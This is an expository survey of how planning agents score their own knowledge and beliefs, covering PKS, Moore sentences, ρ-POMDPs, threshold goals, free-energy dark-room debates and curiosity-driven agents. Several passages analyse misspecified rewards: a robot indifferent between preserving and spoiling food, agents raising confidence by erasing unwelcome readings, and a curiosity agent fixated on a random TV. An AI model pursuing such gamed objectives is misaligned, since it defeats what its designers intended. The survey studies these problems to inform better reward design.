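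Later actions can make an agent's knowledge of the present out of date, but not its knowledge of the past. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994), the paper on the planner XII, notes that after XII compresses a file, it no longer knows the file's length, even if it had just measured it. It could still know how long the file was before compression. In PKS, an agent's knowledge of earlier states can grow as it acts but never shrinks.

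### What the two conditions miss

A hands-off condition can rule out harmless plans. In another of Petrick and Bacchus's examples, the agent has to copy a file into a directory that accepts copies only when a permission is on, but it doesn't know whether the permission is on. PKS finds a plan that checks the permission and, if it is off, turns it on, copies the file and turns it off again, so the new copy is the only change. A hands-off condition on the permission would forbid this plan and leave no way to copy the file when the permission is off.

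The condition also protects only the fact that it names. An agent that must learn whether the liquid is poisonous, without changing whether it is poisonous, may still kill the lawn to find out. The condition doesn't restrain anyone else either. If a neighbour repaints the door while the robot is on its way to look, the robot has met the condition, but the colour it sees is not the one its owner asked about. Under a goal about the door's initial colour, the robot would have failed.

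A goal about a fact's initial value has the opposite weakness, because it lets the agent change the fact after learning it. Golden writes that changing a fact "after determining its initial value is fine", and renaming a file requires doing so. But an owner who wants curtains to match the front door does not want the robot to learn that the door is green and then paint it red.

Golden's "tidiness" goals partly address this by combining the two times. The agent may alter a fact as long as it restores the initial value by the end, as PKS does with the permission. This still allows damage before the value is restored. A robot could turn off a freezer in the morning and turn it back on in the evening, restoring the switch but letting the food thaw. The designer would have to think of the food beforehand and add a condition about it. Requiring the agent to learn the initial colour and to leave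 it unchanged works well for a simple question about a door. But when an errand has to change something, neither requirement replaces a list of what the owner wants left alone.

Both conditions also cover only cases where the agent makes the fact true by changing the world. The logics of Petrick and Bacchus and of Thielscher assume that the real world is always among those the agent considers possible, so the agent can't know anything false, even if its sensor is jammed or its memory overwritten. But a working planner checks its goal against its own records, which are only as accurate as the programmer's descriptions of the actions. If a description omits an action's effect on the sensor, the planner may record a false belief as knowledge.

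### Tests that use up what they test

Thielscher calls an action "pure sensing" if it leaves the state of the world unchanged. Many useful tests do change it. In their first paper on PKS, Petrick and Bacchus describe an action that drops an object, breaking it if it is fragile, and another that inspects an object for damage. With postdiction, which comes from the second paper, an agent can use these actions to test for fragility. It drops a vase that it knows to be whole, inspects it, and concludes that the vase was fragile if it is now broken and not fragile if it is still whole.

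Suppose the agent wants to know whether the vase is fragile and to have it whole at the end, and has only this one test. If the vase is sturdy, the test achieves both goals, but if it is fragile, the agent finds that out by breaking it. The agent therefore has no plan that is sure to achieve both goals, although it could achieve either one alone. Requiring it to restore the initial state doesn't help, because it can't repair a broken vase.

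Golden and colleagues take a more drastic case from Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A man must open one of two doors, with a lady behind one and a tiger behind the other. He can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, which uses up his only chance to choose. A winning one-step plan exists, but no planner could identify it in advance. Golden and colleagues raise this as a problem for the usual definition of a complete planner, one that finds a plan whenever there is one.

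### Truths that end when someone learns them

The vase breaks because the test does something physical to it. Other truths end when someone learns them even though nothing outside the agent changes, because they are partly about the agent's ignorance. Let p be "the door is red", and consider the sentence

p ∧ ¬K(p)

or "the door is red and the agent does not know it". Philosophers call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who puzzled over remarks such as "it is raining, but I do not believe it". The sentence may well be true, but the agent cannot know it. To know both halves, it would have to know that the door is red, and then the second half would be false.

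Suppose a truthful friend tells the agent this sentence when the door is in fact red but the agent thinks it may be green. Dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies how knowledge changes, treats learning that a sentence is true as an update that deletes every possible world in which it was false just before the update. In the red world the friend's sentence is true, because the door is red and the agent can't yet rule out green. In the green world it is false, because the door isn't red. The update therefore deletes the green world and leaves only the red one. The agent now knows that the door is red, so the friend's sentence has become false.

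Logicians write [φ]ψ for "after a truthful update with φ, ψ is true". For any plain fact p, meaning one that isn't itself about knowledge, the following always holds:

[p ∧ ¬K(p)] ¬(p ∧ ¬K(p))

The update leaves only worlds in which p was true. It doesn't change the door, so p is still true in all of them and the agent knows p. Sentences that always remain true after such an update are called successful. They include "The door is red" but not the Moore sentence.

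The friend's remark was true when the friend made it, and from it the agent now knows that the door was red and that, until a moment ago, it didn't know this. Petrick and Bacchus draw the same distinction in their formal account of PKS, which separates what an agent now knows about the previous state from what it knew when it was in that state. So the agent can reach the goal of knowing whether the Moore sentence was true at the start, but not the goal of knowing that it is true now. Mentioning the starting time, which stopped the agent from painting the door, also solves this problem.

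In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that uses the Moore sentence to derive a limit on knowledge in general. Here K(p) means that someone knows p at some time.

1. Suppose that every truth can be known.
2. Suppose also that some truth p is never known by anyone. Then p ∧ ¬K(p) is true.
3. By the first assumption, it is possible for someone to know p ∧ ¬K(p).
4. Anyone who knows this knows both halves, so in that possible case K(p) is true, and someone knows ¬K(p).
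5. Whatever anyone knows is true, so ¬K(p) is true as well, which contradicts K(p).

The two assumptions therefore can't both be true. If every truth can be known, then every truth is known by someone at some time. This result is called the paradox of knowability. Some philosophers hold that a statement can't be true unless someone could in principle come to know it, and Fitch's argument appears to commit them to the absurd claim that no truth stays unknown forever.

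Dynamic epistemic logic suggests a more modest principle, that every plain fact can be known. Here "p can be known" means that some truthful update would lead the agent to know p. This holds for plain facts, such as the colour of a door, because the agent can learn them. The truths that can't be known, such as Moore sentences, are ones that depend on what the agent knows. The original principle still fails, because it covered every truth.

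The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed a different repair in 1985. On her view, someone in another possible situation could know that p is true and unknown in our situation. This resembles the planner's reference to the starting time, but uses situations instead of times. Critics doubt that a person in a merely possible situation could think about our situation in particular. The version with times avoids this objection because an agent can keep a record of its own earlier ignorance.

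A Moore sentence can also be a goal. Suppose a robot's goal is that the door should be red and that the robot should not know it. A neighbour could bring this about by painting the door while the robot is out. But PUCCINI counts satisfy(P) as achieved only if the agent knows P at the end, and the robot can never know this P. PKS cannot express this goal, because it builds goals from questions about what the agent knows, so it can require K(p) or ¬K(p) but not p by itself. An agent that has to confirm its own success cannot pursue such a goal, but an agent that doesn't have to could ask the neighbour to toss a coin, paint the door red if it lands heads, and keep the result secret.

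## When an agent wants to look and when it prefers not to

An agent that scores its own beliefs may give up something else it values to get a thermometer reading, or it may refuse a reading offered for nothing. The shape of the scoring function determines which it does. The explanation starts with Bayes' rule, under which the average of the beliefs the agent might hold after looking equals the belief it holds now.

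### The expected belief equals the present belief

Let b(s) be the agent's present probability for state s, and let bₒ(s) be its probability after observation o. Bayes' rule gives bₒ(s) = Pr(o | s) b(s) / Pr(o). To average the later beliefs, multiply each by the probability of its observation and add them up:

Σₒ Pr(o) bₒ(s) = Σₒ Pr(o | s) b(s) = b(s)

The factor Pr(o) cancels, and in any given state the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1. This is why the two possible beliefs in the cold store, 0.955 and 0.206, averaged to 0.7 when weighted by probability, with a "cold" reading having probability 0.66.

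So the robot cannot plan to become more confident that the store is cold just by looking. If it expected a reading to make it more confident on average, it should already be more confident.

Taking many readings and stopping at a good moment does not help either. Suppose the robot keeps reading until "cold" readings outnumber "warm" ones, which brings its belief to 21/22, or about 0.955. This is certain to happen eventually in a cold store and has probability 1/9 in a warm one, so the robot's overall chance of reaching 0.955 is 0.7 + 0.3/9, or about 0.733. Otherwise it reads forever and its belief sinks towards 0. Its average belief is therefore 0.733 × 0.955, which is 0.7 again. No other stopping rule can reach 0.955 more often, because the average must stay at 0.7 and a belief cannot fall below 0.

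The result assumes that looking changes nothing else, that the robot updates correctly, and that its memory stays intact. Suppose the robot has to open the door to read the thermometer, and opening the door warms a cold store one time in ten. Its later beliefs then average 0.63, the belief it predicts for just after the door opens. When the robot's actions can change the temperature, its average later belief equals the belief it predicts for after the action, so it can plan to become more confident that the store is cold by running the cooler.

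If the robot ignores every "warm" reading, its confidence rises to 0.955 with probability 0.66 and otherwise stays at 0.7, for an average of 0.868. It gets the same average if it updates correctly but can erase a "warm" reading from its memory. Either fault would let it plan to become more confident without changing the store.

The average also uses the robot's own probabilities. Someone who already knows the store is cold expects the robot's belief to rise to 0.880 on average, because they expect a "cold" reading nine times in ten.

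### Convex, concave and linear scores

Now let f(b) be the robot's score for holding belief b. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the line never runs above it. For a convex f, Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

Σₒ Pr(o) f(bₒ) ≥ f(Σₒ Pr(o) bₒ) = f(b)

The left side is the expected score after looking. The right side is the score without looking, because the average belief after looking is b. A robot with a convex score therefore never expects to lose by looking. For a concave score the inequality is reversed, and for a linear score the two sides are equal.

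Here are five scores for the robot in the cold store, where b is its probability that the store is cold and H is entropy:

| Score | Shape | Without looking | Average after one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −H(b), for certainty | convex | −0.881 | −0.425 |
| b² | convex | 0.490 | 0.616 |
| 10b | linear | 7 | 7 |
| √b | concave | 0.837 | 0.799 |
| H(b), for uncertainty | concave | 0.881 | 0.425 |

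The scores b², 10b and √b all rise as the robot becomes more confident that the store is cold. A robot scored by b² would give something up for a reading, one scored by 10b is indifferent, and one scored by √b would give something up to avoid a reading. Under √b, a fall in confidence from 0.7 to 0.206 lowers the score much more than a rise to 0.955 raises it. So we can't predict whether an agent will check just from knowing that it wants to believe something.

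Certainty, measured as negative entropy, is convex because entropy is concave. Lauri and colleagues' definition of an uncertainty measure allows only non-negative concave functions, so a reward for low uncertainty in their sense never discourages looking.

As long as the belief is correct, the linear score is equivalent to the ordinary reward for a cold store. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (Yotam and Indelman, 2023) derives a matching result for a robot that fixes all its actions in advance. The robot's expected reward from the states does not depend on what it will observe. This no longer holds once the robot can choose later actions based on its readings, and it may then want to look because the reading helps it to act.

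### Threshold goals

Many natural instructions set a threshold, such as "be at least 60% sure that the store is cold". Suppose the robot scores 1 if its final belief meets the threshold and 0 if not. It starts out 70% sure, so it scores 1 if it does nothing. If it takes a reading, it scores 1 only if the reading is "cold", which lowers its expected score to 0.66, so it should not use the thermometer. An inspector who has to certify that he is at least 60% sure has the same reason not to check again.

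With the threshold at 95%, the robot scores 0 without looking and 0.66 after one reading, so it looks. If it can take as many readings as it likes, it should stop as soon as its belief reaches 0.955, which gives it the 0.733 chance worked out above. If it never stopped, its belief would settle on the truth and its chance would drop to 0.7.

A threshold can even make a worse thermometer more attractive. A perfect thermometer has a 0.7 probability of making the robot certain of "cold". A flawed one might always show "cold" in a cold store but also show it 12% of the time in a warm one. It would then show "cold" with probability 0.736, and that reading would raise the robot's belief in "cold" to 0.7 / 0.736, or 0.951, just over the threshold. The robot prefers the flawed thermometer, even knowing the flaw, because it is more likely to take the robot past the threshold. Under a convex score,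 the robot would never prefer the flawed thermometer, because learning the truth after a poor reading cannot lower the expected score.

The instruction could also require confidence in either answer. "Be at least 75% sure whether the store is cold" scores 0 at first and 1 after any reading, since a "cold" reading makes the robot 95.5% sure the store is cold and a "warm" reading makes it 79.4% sure the store is warm. An agent can plan to become more confident in whichever answer turns out to be better supported. But this kind of threshold can also discourage looking. If the threshold is 65% and the thermometer is right only 60% of the time, a "warm" reading leaves the robot 60.9% sure the store is cold, which is below the threshold it had already passed.

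### Planning with a score on beliefs

The standard framework for such goals is the ρ-POMDP, which Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) introduced in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. It keeps the states, actions, observations and probabilities of an ordinary POMDP, but replaces the reward r(s, a) on states and actions with a reward ρ(b, a) on beliefs and actions. The paper gives the example of a hidden object, which an agent can locate without seeing it by ruling out every place but one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture this success, and including the agent's whole history in the state would make the number of states unmanageably large.

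Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-posed problem should include what the information is for. They answer that designers often separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows beforehand what the system will find.

To plan several steps ahead, the agent computes the value of each belief from the values of the beliefs that might follow it:

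Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(bₐₒ)]

Here n is the number of steps left, bₐₒ is the belief after action a and observation o, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The planner can't store a value for every belief because there are infinitely many. In an ordinary POMDP, the expected reward of any fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief, so the value of the best plan is the upper edge of a set of lines. The planner can store a finite list of these lines instead.

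Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, the value function is convex at every step, because averaging, adding and taking a maximum all preserve convexity. Negative entropy is a curve, so no finite list of lines reproduces it exactly, but a planner can approximate it from below with tangents, and the error shrinks as it adds tangents at more beliefs. Proving that the error shrinks took extra work because the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a belief approaches 0 or 1.

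### Paying for a correct guess

*Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) compares the ρ-POMDP with the POMDP with information rewards (POMDP-IR), which co-author Matthijs Spaan had proposed earlier with others. In a POMDP-IR, the agent guesses the state at each step alongside its normal action. The guess doesn't affect the world, but the agent receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

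In the cold store, the robot's best guess before looking is "cold", which is right with probability 0.7. After a reading it guesses whatever the thermometer shows and is right with probability 0.9. It looks because looking improves its guesses, although it never receives a reward for certainty itself.

If a reward depends only on the store's temperature, its expected value is a straight line in the agent's belief. When the reward also depends on the agent's guess, each possible guess has its own straight line, and an agent that always makes the best guess gets the maximum of these lines, which is convex.

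Satsangi and colleagues prove that the two frameworks are equivalent when ρ is the upper edge of finitely many lines. They turn a ρ-POMDP into a POMDP-IR by creating one guess for each line. If a planner approximates negative entropy with tangents at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, the reward is −0.515 bits for a correct guess and −1.737 bits for a wrong one. Without the minus signs, these are the amounts of uncertainty that the robot would resolve by learning that the store is cold or that it is warm.

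In this example, two tangents are also a rough approximation. They give the exact score before the reading, −0.881, but an average of −0.637 after it instead of the true −0.425. The planner therefore values the reading at about 0.244 bits rather than 0.456.

If an agent can choose from only a few guesses, it may have no incentive to look. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the store is cold. A "warm" reading would reduce this to about 68%, so the robot would guess "cold" whatever the thermometer showed, and it has a 95% chance of being right with or without the reading. Yet the reading would reduce its expected entropy from 0.286 to 0.171 bits. Adding more tangents, and so more kinds of guess, would give it some reason to look.

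A designer can also let the agent decline to guess. Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, use this version for a patrolling robot that reports the colour of an alarm to a human operator. The robot either commits to a value or chooses "null", which pays nothing. To make it commit only when its belief exceeds a threshold β, the designer sets

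reward for a correct commitment = ((1 − β) / β) × penalty for a wrong one

so that committing at a belief of exactly β breaks even. For a 60% threshold, a reward of 1 goes with a penalty of 1.5. If the cold-store robot may commit only to "cold", it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 without looking. With a reading, it commits after "cold" and declines after "warm", for an expected 0.63 − 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.585. The robot with the plain 60% threshold refused to look, but this one wants to, because its reward keeps rising above the threshold. A designer who wants an agent to act only when it is 60% sure, and still to welcome evidence, should use the second scheme.

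Scoring an agent's beliefs is equivalent to rewarding its guesses only while those beliefs are correct. If the agent writes a 1 into its memory, its belief score rises but its average reward for guesses does not.

Choosing where to look is hard when an agent has many sensors. For example, there are 1,140 ways to choose 3 cameras out of 20. Instead of comparing them all, Satsangi and colleagues add one camera at a time, taking whichever improves the expected result most, which requires evaluating only 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 options. They prove a limit on how much this method can lose compared with the best choice under certain conditions, chiefly that each extra camera adds less when more are already on. On tracking data from cameras in a shopping mall, their method performed about as well as existing planners with a fraction of the computation. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards*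 (2020) extends rewards for correct predictions to teams of agents, basing the reward on the team's joint estimate.

### Planning when the score is not convex

Convexity does not help a designer who wants an agent to stay ignorant. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning (Revised version)* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) mentions medical and household systems that should learn some things but little about confidential ones. It also considers a museum monitor that scores 1 when its certainty about a visitor's location reaches a threshold. This score is not convex because it jumps at the threshold.

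The planners by Thomas and colleagues sample possible futures instead of storing lines. A standard sampling planner follows one imagined state through each future, but a single state does not show how uncertain the agent would be there. Their planners therefore track a small collection of possible states along each path and estimate the belief from them. Thomas and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if ρ is continuous, so the proof does not cover the museum monitor's jump. They also have a slower planner that computes each belief exactly and needs only a bounded score.

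Another approach relies on scores that cannot change too steeply. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if some constant L limits its slope everywhere. If V is 5 at one belief and L is 2, then V must lie between 4.8 and 5.2 at any belief within a distance of 0.1. The planner can build upper and lower bounds on the whole value function from enough such points, whether or not the function is convex.

This requires the value function to have a finite L. For plans with no fixed end, earlier work on ρ-POMDPs had proved this only for discount factors below 0.5, where a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) extends the result to every discount factor below 1.

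The product Pr(o) × V(bₒ) was hard to handle in the earlier proofs because both factors change with the present belief. Molloy avoids the product by working with beliefs before the agent scales them to sum to 1. In the cold store, a "cold" reading gives 0.63 for cold and 0.03 for warm, and their sum, 0.66, is the probability of the reading. If doubling the pair also doubles its value, that value already includes the factor Pr(o). The slope of V is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest slope of the reward, where the reward is extended to these unscaled beliefs.

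Molloy tested the method on a simulated agent in a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges join up. The agent sees only whether its square is black or white, and each move fails one time in five. One version received rewards for being certain which column it was in, and another for being uncertain. Over 100 runs of 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95, the results were:

| Policy | Steps with the correct best guess | Average belief in the true column |
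|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for certainty | 98.8 | 0.983 |
| Random moves | 83.8 | 0.776 |
| Rewarded for uncertainty | 37.2 | 0.343 |

Neither version of the agent could avoid seeing the colours. The one rewarded for uncertainty kept its belief close to one in three, the value for complete ignorance, by choosing moves after which the colours revealed little. These simulations support the method but do not establish how good its policies are in general. Molloy does not prove that the computed bounds remain valid as the planner refines them, and leaves this for later work.

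### Why free information helps a decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that seems to conflict with any preference for ignorance. If an agent maximizes expected utility and information is free, then looking before it decides never lowers its expected utility. Let u(s, a) be the utility of action a in state s. Then

Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ Σₛ bₒ(s) u(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(s, a)

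The agent could always look and then take the action it would have taken anyway. Because its possible later beliefs average to its present belief, this has the same expected value as acting without looking. Choosing the best action for each observation does at least as well. If no observation would change the agent's choice, looking and not looking have equal expected value.

This is the convexity argument again. When the robot had to get the store cold by evening, running the cooler was worth 8 and leaving it off was worth 10b. The value of its belief was therefore the larger of 8 and 10b, which is convex in b, and a free reading raised its expected utility from 8 to 9.02.

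Good's theorem doesn't apply to the robot that must be at least 60% sure, because the theorem assumes that utility depends only on the state of the world and the action. This robot's utility depends on its belief. It turns down free information and still maximizes expected utility, because the reading could leave it less than 60% sure.

### People who avoid information

People sometimes turn down information that looks useful. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. A genetic test can detect the gene years before symptoms appear. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk took the test, although it cost them little and the result matters for decisions such as when to retire.

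A concave score is one possible explanation. If a person's peace of mind depends on how strongly she believes she is healthy, and bad news would hurt more than good news would help, she is like the robot scored by √b. She could prefer not to know even if her beliefs are accurate.

Oster and colleagues found that untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions as if they did not have the disease. The explanation above does not predict this, because someone who dreaded the result but accepted the 50% risk would be expected to make at least some plans for it. The researchers instead favour a model in which people hold overly optimistic beliefs because these make the present more pleasant, and a test would end the optimism. Such people are not updating correctly, so the rule that expected belief equals present belief does not describe them.

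Investors show a milder form of avoidance. *The Ostrich Effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) found that they checked the value of their investments less often after the market had fallen. They already had reason to expect bad news, but apparently preferred not to see the exact figure.

Someone who refuses information may not care about her beliefs for their own sake. She may decline a genetic test because an insurer could ask for the result, or because a relative would learn about his own risk from it. Taking the test would then change more than her beliefs, so she could have good reason to refuse even if she cared only about the consequences.

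## Rewards for certainty, for surprise and for learning

A robot that scores its own certainty never expects to lose by reading the thermometer, but it may have something better to do. Suppose that running the cooler leaves the store cold 99 times in 100, whatever the temperature was before. One reading leaves an expected entropy of about 0.425 bits. Running the cooler, with no reading at all, leaves

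H(0.99) = 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644 ≈ 0.081 bits

The robot would need four readings to do better than this, since three leave 0.125 bits of uncertainty on average and four leave 0.071. It therefore runs the cooler if every action carries the same penalty.

A heater that leaves the store warm 99 times in 100 also leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty. A robot rewarded only for certainty is therefore indifferent between keeping the food and spoiling it. If the heater worked 995 times in 1,000, it would leave only 0.045 bits, and the robot would choose it. This is the same problem as in the painted door example, but with probabilities instead of knowledge.

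The preference for acting disappears if the designer ties the reward to what was true at a fixed time, as with the planners' goals about a fact's initial value. For example, the robot could be rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about whether the store was cold at nine o'clock, before it did anything. A reading taken before it acts still reduces that uncertainty by 0.456 bits. Running the cooler doesn't reduce it, and also makes the present temperature independent of the earlier one, so later readings can't reduce it either.

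### Five things a designer can reward

People use "wanting to know" loosely to describe several rewards, including certainty about the present and information about a fixed question. Five of these rewards have simple definitions.

The certainty score used so far, −H(b), rewards low entropy about the present state. The score for successful prediction is log₂ q(o), where q(o) is the probability the agent gave to observation o just before receiving it. This score is 0 if the agent was certain of o and negative otherwise. The score for surprise is the same quantity with the opposite sign, −log₂ q(o). Information gain about a fixed question Q is H(Q) − H(Q given o), the fall in the agent's uncertainty about Q when it observes o.

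Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much the agent's actions can determine its later sensor readings:

max over p(a) of I(A; O′)

Here A is the action, O′ is the later reading, and I is their mutual information, the expected fall in uncertainty about one from learning the other. The agent need not choose its actions according to p(a). The maximum is the number of bits it could send to its own sensor if it tried.

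In the cold store, a robot with both the cooler and the heater gets the reading it aimed for with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. Its empowerment is 1 − H(0.892), or about 0.506 bits. With a perfect thermometer, its empowerment would be 0.919 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment has an incentive to keep the cooler, the heater and the thermometer working, but no incentive to keep the store cold.

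Two imaginary places show how these rewards differ. In the dark room, nothing moves, and the agent's sensor shows "dark" whatever the agent does. The noisy screen shows one of eight equally likely patterns each second, and the agent can't influence which. The agent already knows how both places work and can leave either for somewhere more ordinary.

| Reward | In the dark room | Before the noisy screen |
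|---|---|---|
| Low entropy about the present state | no uncertainty, so it stays | 3 bits before it sees each pattern, none afterwards |
| Successful prediction | the best possible score, so it stays | −3 every second, so it leaves |
| Surprise | 0, so it leaves | 3 every second, so it stays |
| Information gain about a fixed question | 0, so it leaves if it can learn more elsewhere | 0, so it leaves if it can learn more elsewhere |
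| Empowerment | 0, so it leaves for a place where its actions matter | 0, so it leaves for a place where its actions matter |

The first two rewards are easy to confuse. An agent that sees each pattern clearly is certain of the present state as soon as it looks, so the screen does not lower its score if the designer scores its belief after the observation. An agent scored on its predictions must make them before it looks, and its average score cannot exceed −3, however skilled it is.

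If the agent has a remote control with a power switch, it can choose whether its next reading is a pattern or a blank, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. A button that only calls up another random pattern gives it none. The agent rewarded for prediction would use the power switch once, to get the blank, and never again.

By changing the world, an agent can make its observations easier to predict, just as it can make itself more certain. Before the robot does anything, the expected surprise of its thermometer's next reading is 0.925 bits. After the cooler runs, it is 0.494 bits.

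### The objection from the dark room

Some neuroscientists hold that brains do something close to maximizing successful prediction. In Karl Friston's version, the free-energy principle, an organism acts and perceives so as to minimize a quantity called free energy:

F = −log p(o given m) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s given o, m))

Here m is the organism's model of how its sensations arise, and q(s) is its current belief about the hidden state of the world. The first term is the surprise of the observation under the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The organism can reduce the second term by perceiving better, which makes q(s) more accurate. It can reduce the first term only by acting to get observations that are likely under its model.

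If animals act to minimize surprise, critics ask, why don't they find a dark, unchanging room and stay in it? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They reply that surprise is relative to an organism's model of its environment, denoted m. Trapp (2017), in *On the joys of perceiving*, summarizes the reply as saying that organisms carry models in which a place with no change does not exist.

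*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same reply in symbols. The principle concerns H[S|m], the entropy of the states an agent visits given its model m, rather than the plain entropy H[S], which would indeed lead the agent to a dark room if minimized. The model defines what counts as surprising, and evolution can build into it an aversion to dehydration, for example. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to sitting in the dark for a whole day. Such a day then has a surprise of about 10 bits, even if the animal could easily predict each minute from the last.

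The reply works, but it changes what "prediction" means. A forecast changes with the evidence, so an hour of darkness makes more darkness likely. The probabilities in m have to stay fixed, or the animal would come to expect the dark and stay in it. A fixed quantity that the agent changes its observations to match is a goal. In the earlier terms for utility functions, the agent has an observation-based goal with U(o) = log p(o given m). A robot whose model gives a high probability to "cold" readings from thermometers in stores will be "surprised" by a warm reading and run the cooler, as a thermostat would.

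So the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith could restate the objection years later, arguing that the limited appeal of the dark room shows that perception and action have some purpose besides reducing surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies that surprise is always relative to a model and that models differ between species and individuals, so one must work out case by case what an organism minimizes. Godfrey-Smith could accept all of this. If everything that distinguishes a bat from a person goes into the model m, then m provides the explanation, and the instruction to minimize surprise adds little.

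*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of three worries. The first is whether the theory has any empirical content when it covers so much. The second is whether it can specify the niche that an organism's actions lead it to occupy, without simply listing the places where the organism lives. The third is whether it can account for exploration within that niche. Widening the theory's scope gives its defenders more resources for describing a niche, but makes it harder to say how a real organism carries out the minimization.

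### Two parts of expected free energy

Exploration needs a separate answer, because an animal that avoids dark rooms might still never look behind a door. The usual answer is that an agent choosing among plans minimizes the free energy it expects in the future. In its common form, the expected free energy of a plan is

G = −(expected information gain about the state) − (expected log p(o given preferences))

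Expected free energy has an epistemic part and a pragmatic part. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* claims that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves" the dark-room problem. A dark room makes sensory input predictable. A bat might expect to spend long periods in one, but a human does not.

The cold store example shows what each part does. The robot's preferences give probability 0.9 to a "cold" reading and 0.1 to a "warm" one, and every plan ends with a reading. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest G. All figures are in bits.

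| Plan | Expected information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just read | 0.456 | −1.230 | 0.774 |
| Run the cooler, then read | 0.025 | −0.494 | 0.469 |
| Run the heater, then read | 0.025 | −2.980 | 2.955 |

The robot runs the cooler, and only the pragmatic part differs between the cooler and the heater. If the preferences are flat, with probability 0.5 for each reading, just reading has a G of 0.544, against 0.975 for either machine, so the robot looks. A robot rewarded for certainty would still run a machine, because it is rewarded for low entropy whatever the cause. The epistemic part counts only the uncertainty that the observation itself removes, and running the cooler leaves little to remove.

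The epistemic part gives an agent a reason to leave a dark room only when it thinks there is something to find out elsewhere. Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) emphasize this condition in *Cultivating creativity*; Friston and Clark had also co-written the 2012 reply. They write that the original problem ignored the needs of the body and the long time horizons over which many creatures reduce error, but they also think that the intuition behind it "is not completely misplaced". A predictive agent can escape a dark room only if it already believes it should, and it can explore only possibilities that its model already contains. They call this the enlightened room problem.

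In their simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a grid of 10,000 squares, 250 of which hold rewards, and must reach the edge while collecting as many rewards as it can. It knows only its own square and the eight around it, and plans one step ahead. It leaves its dark room because Constant and colleagues wrote into its preferences a strong aversion to the observation that goes with its current square. They look outside the agent for a source of genuinely new behaviour. In some runs they moved the rewards at every step, in others they gave the agent small random probabilities for moves it had treated as impossible, and in others they did both. They argue that people escape their own limits in a similar way, by building surroundings that keep changing what there is to predict.

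### Machines that avoid or seek surprise

Machine-learning researchers have built some agents that are rewarded for avoiding surprise and others that are rewarded for seeking it. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2021) trained agents to avoid surprise. Throughout an episode, the agent fits a simple probability model to the states it has visited so far, and its reward at each step is the log probability of the new state under that model. Because this reward depends on past states, the agent also receives the model's current parameters as input. Without any reward for the tasks, agents learned to clear rows in the falling-block game Tetris, to avoid fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and to keep a simulated human body from falling over.

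None of these worlds contains a dark room. Blocks keep falling and enemies keep shooting, so an agent that does nothing soon reaches unfamiliar states, and staying alive happens to be the most predictable option. The agent's preferences come from its history. If a store has been cold in eight of the last ten readings, a robot with this reward gets log₂ 0.8, or −0.32, for another "cold" and −2.32 for a "warm", so it keeps the store cold. If the store had started warm, the same robot would have learned to keep it warm.

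*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that sees only a small area around itself and is rewarded for low entropy in its beliefs about hidden states, including those out of sight. One test world has an empty room, which serves as a dark room, and a busy room where particles move about. The agent can stop a particle permanently by tagging it. Waiting in the empty room works well for an agent rewarded for predictable observations, but this agent becomes less and less sure where the particles are while it waits. It therefore learns, by trial and error, to find the particles and stop them, because a particle that no longer moves needs no further watching.

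The opposite reward, for surprise, became popular as a way to make agents explore. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, with no reward except the error in their own predictions of what they would see next. This often produced good play, since a player that dies early keeps seeing the same opening scenes, which it can already predict. The researchers then added a television to a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could not learn to predict the next picture, so the television kept giving it reward. Agents took far longer to learn to reach the maze's goal, though some did when trained for long enough.

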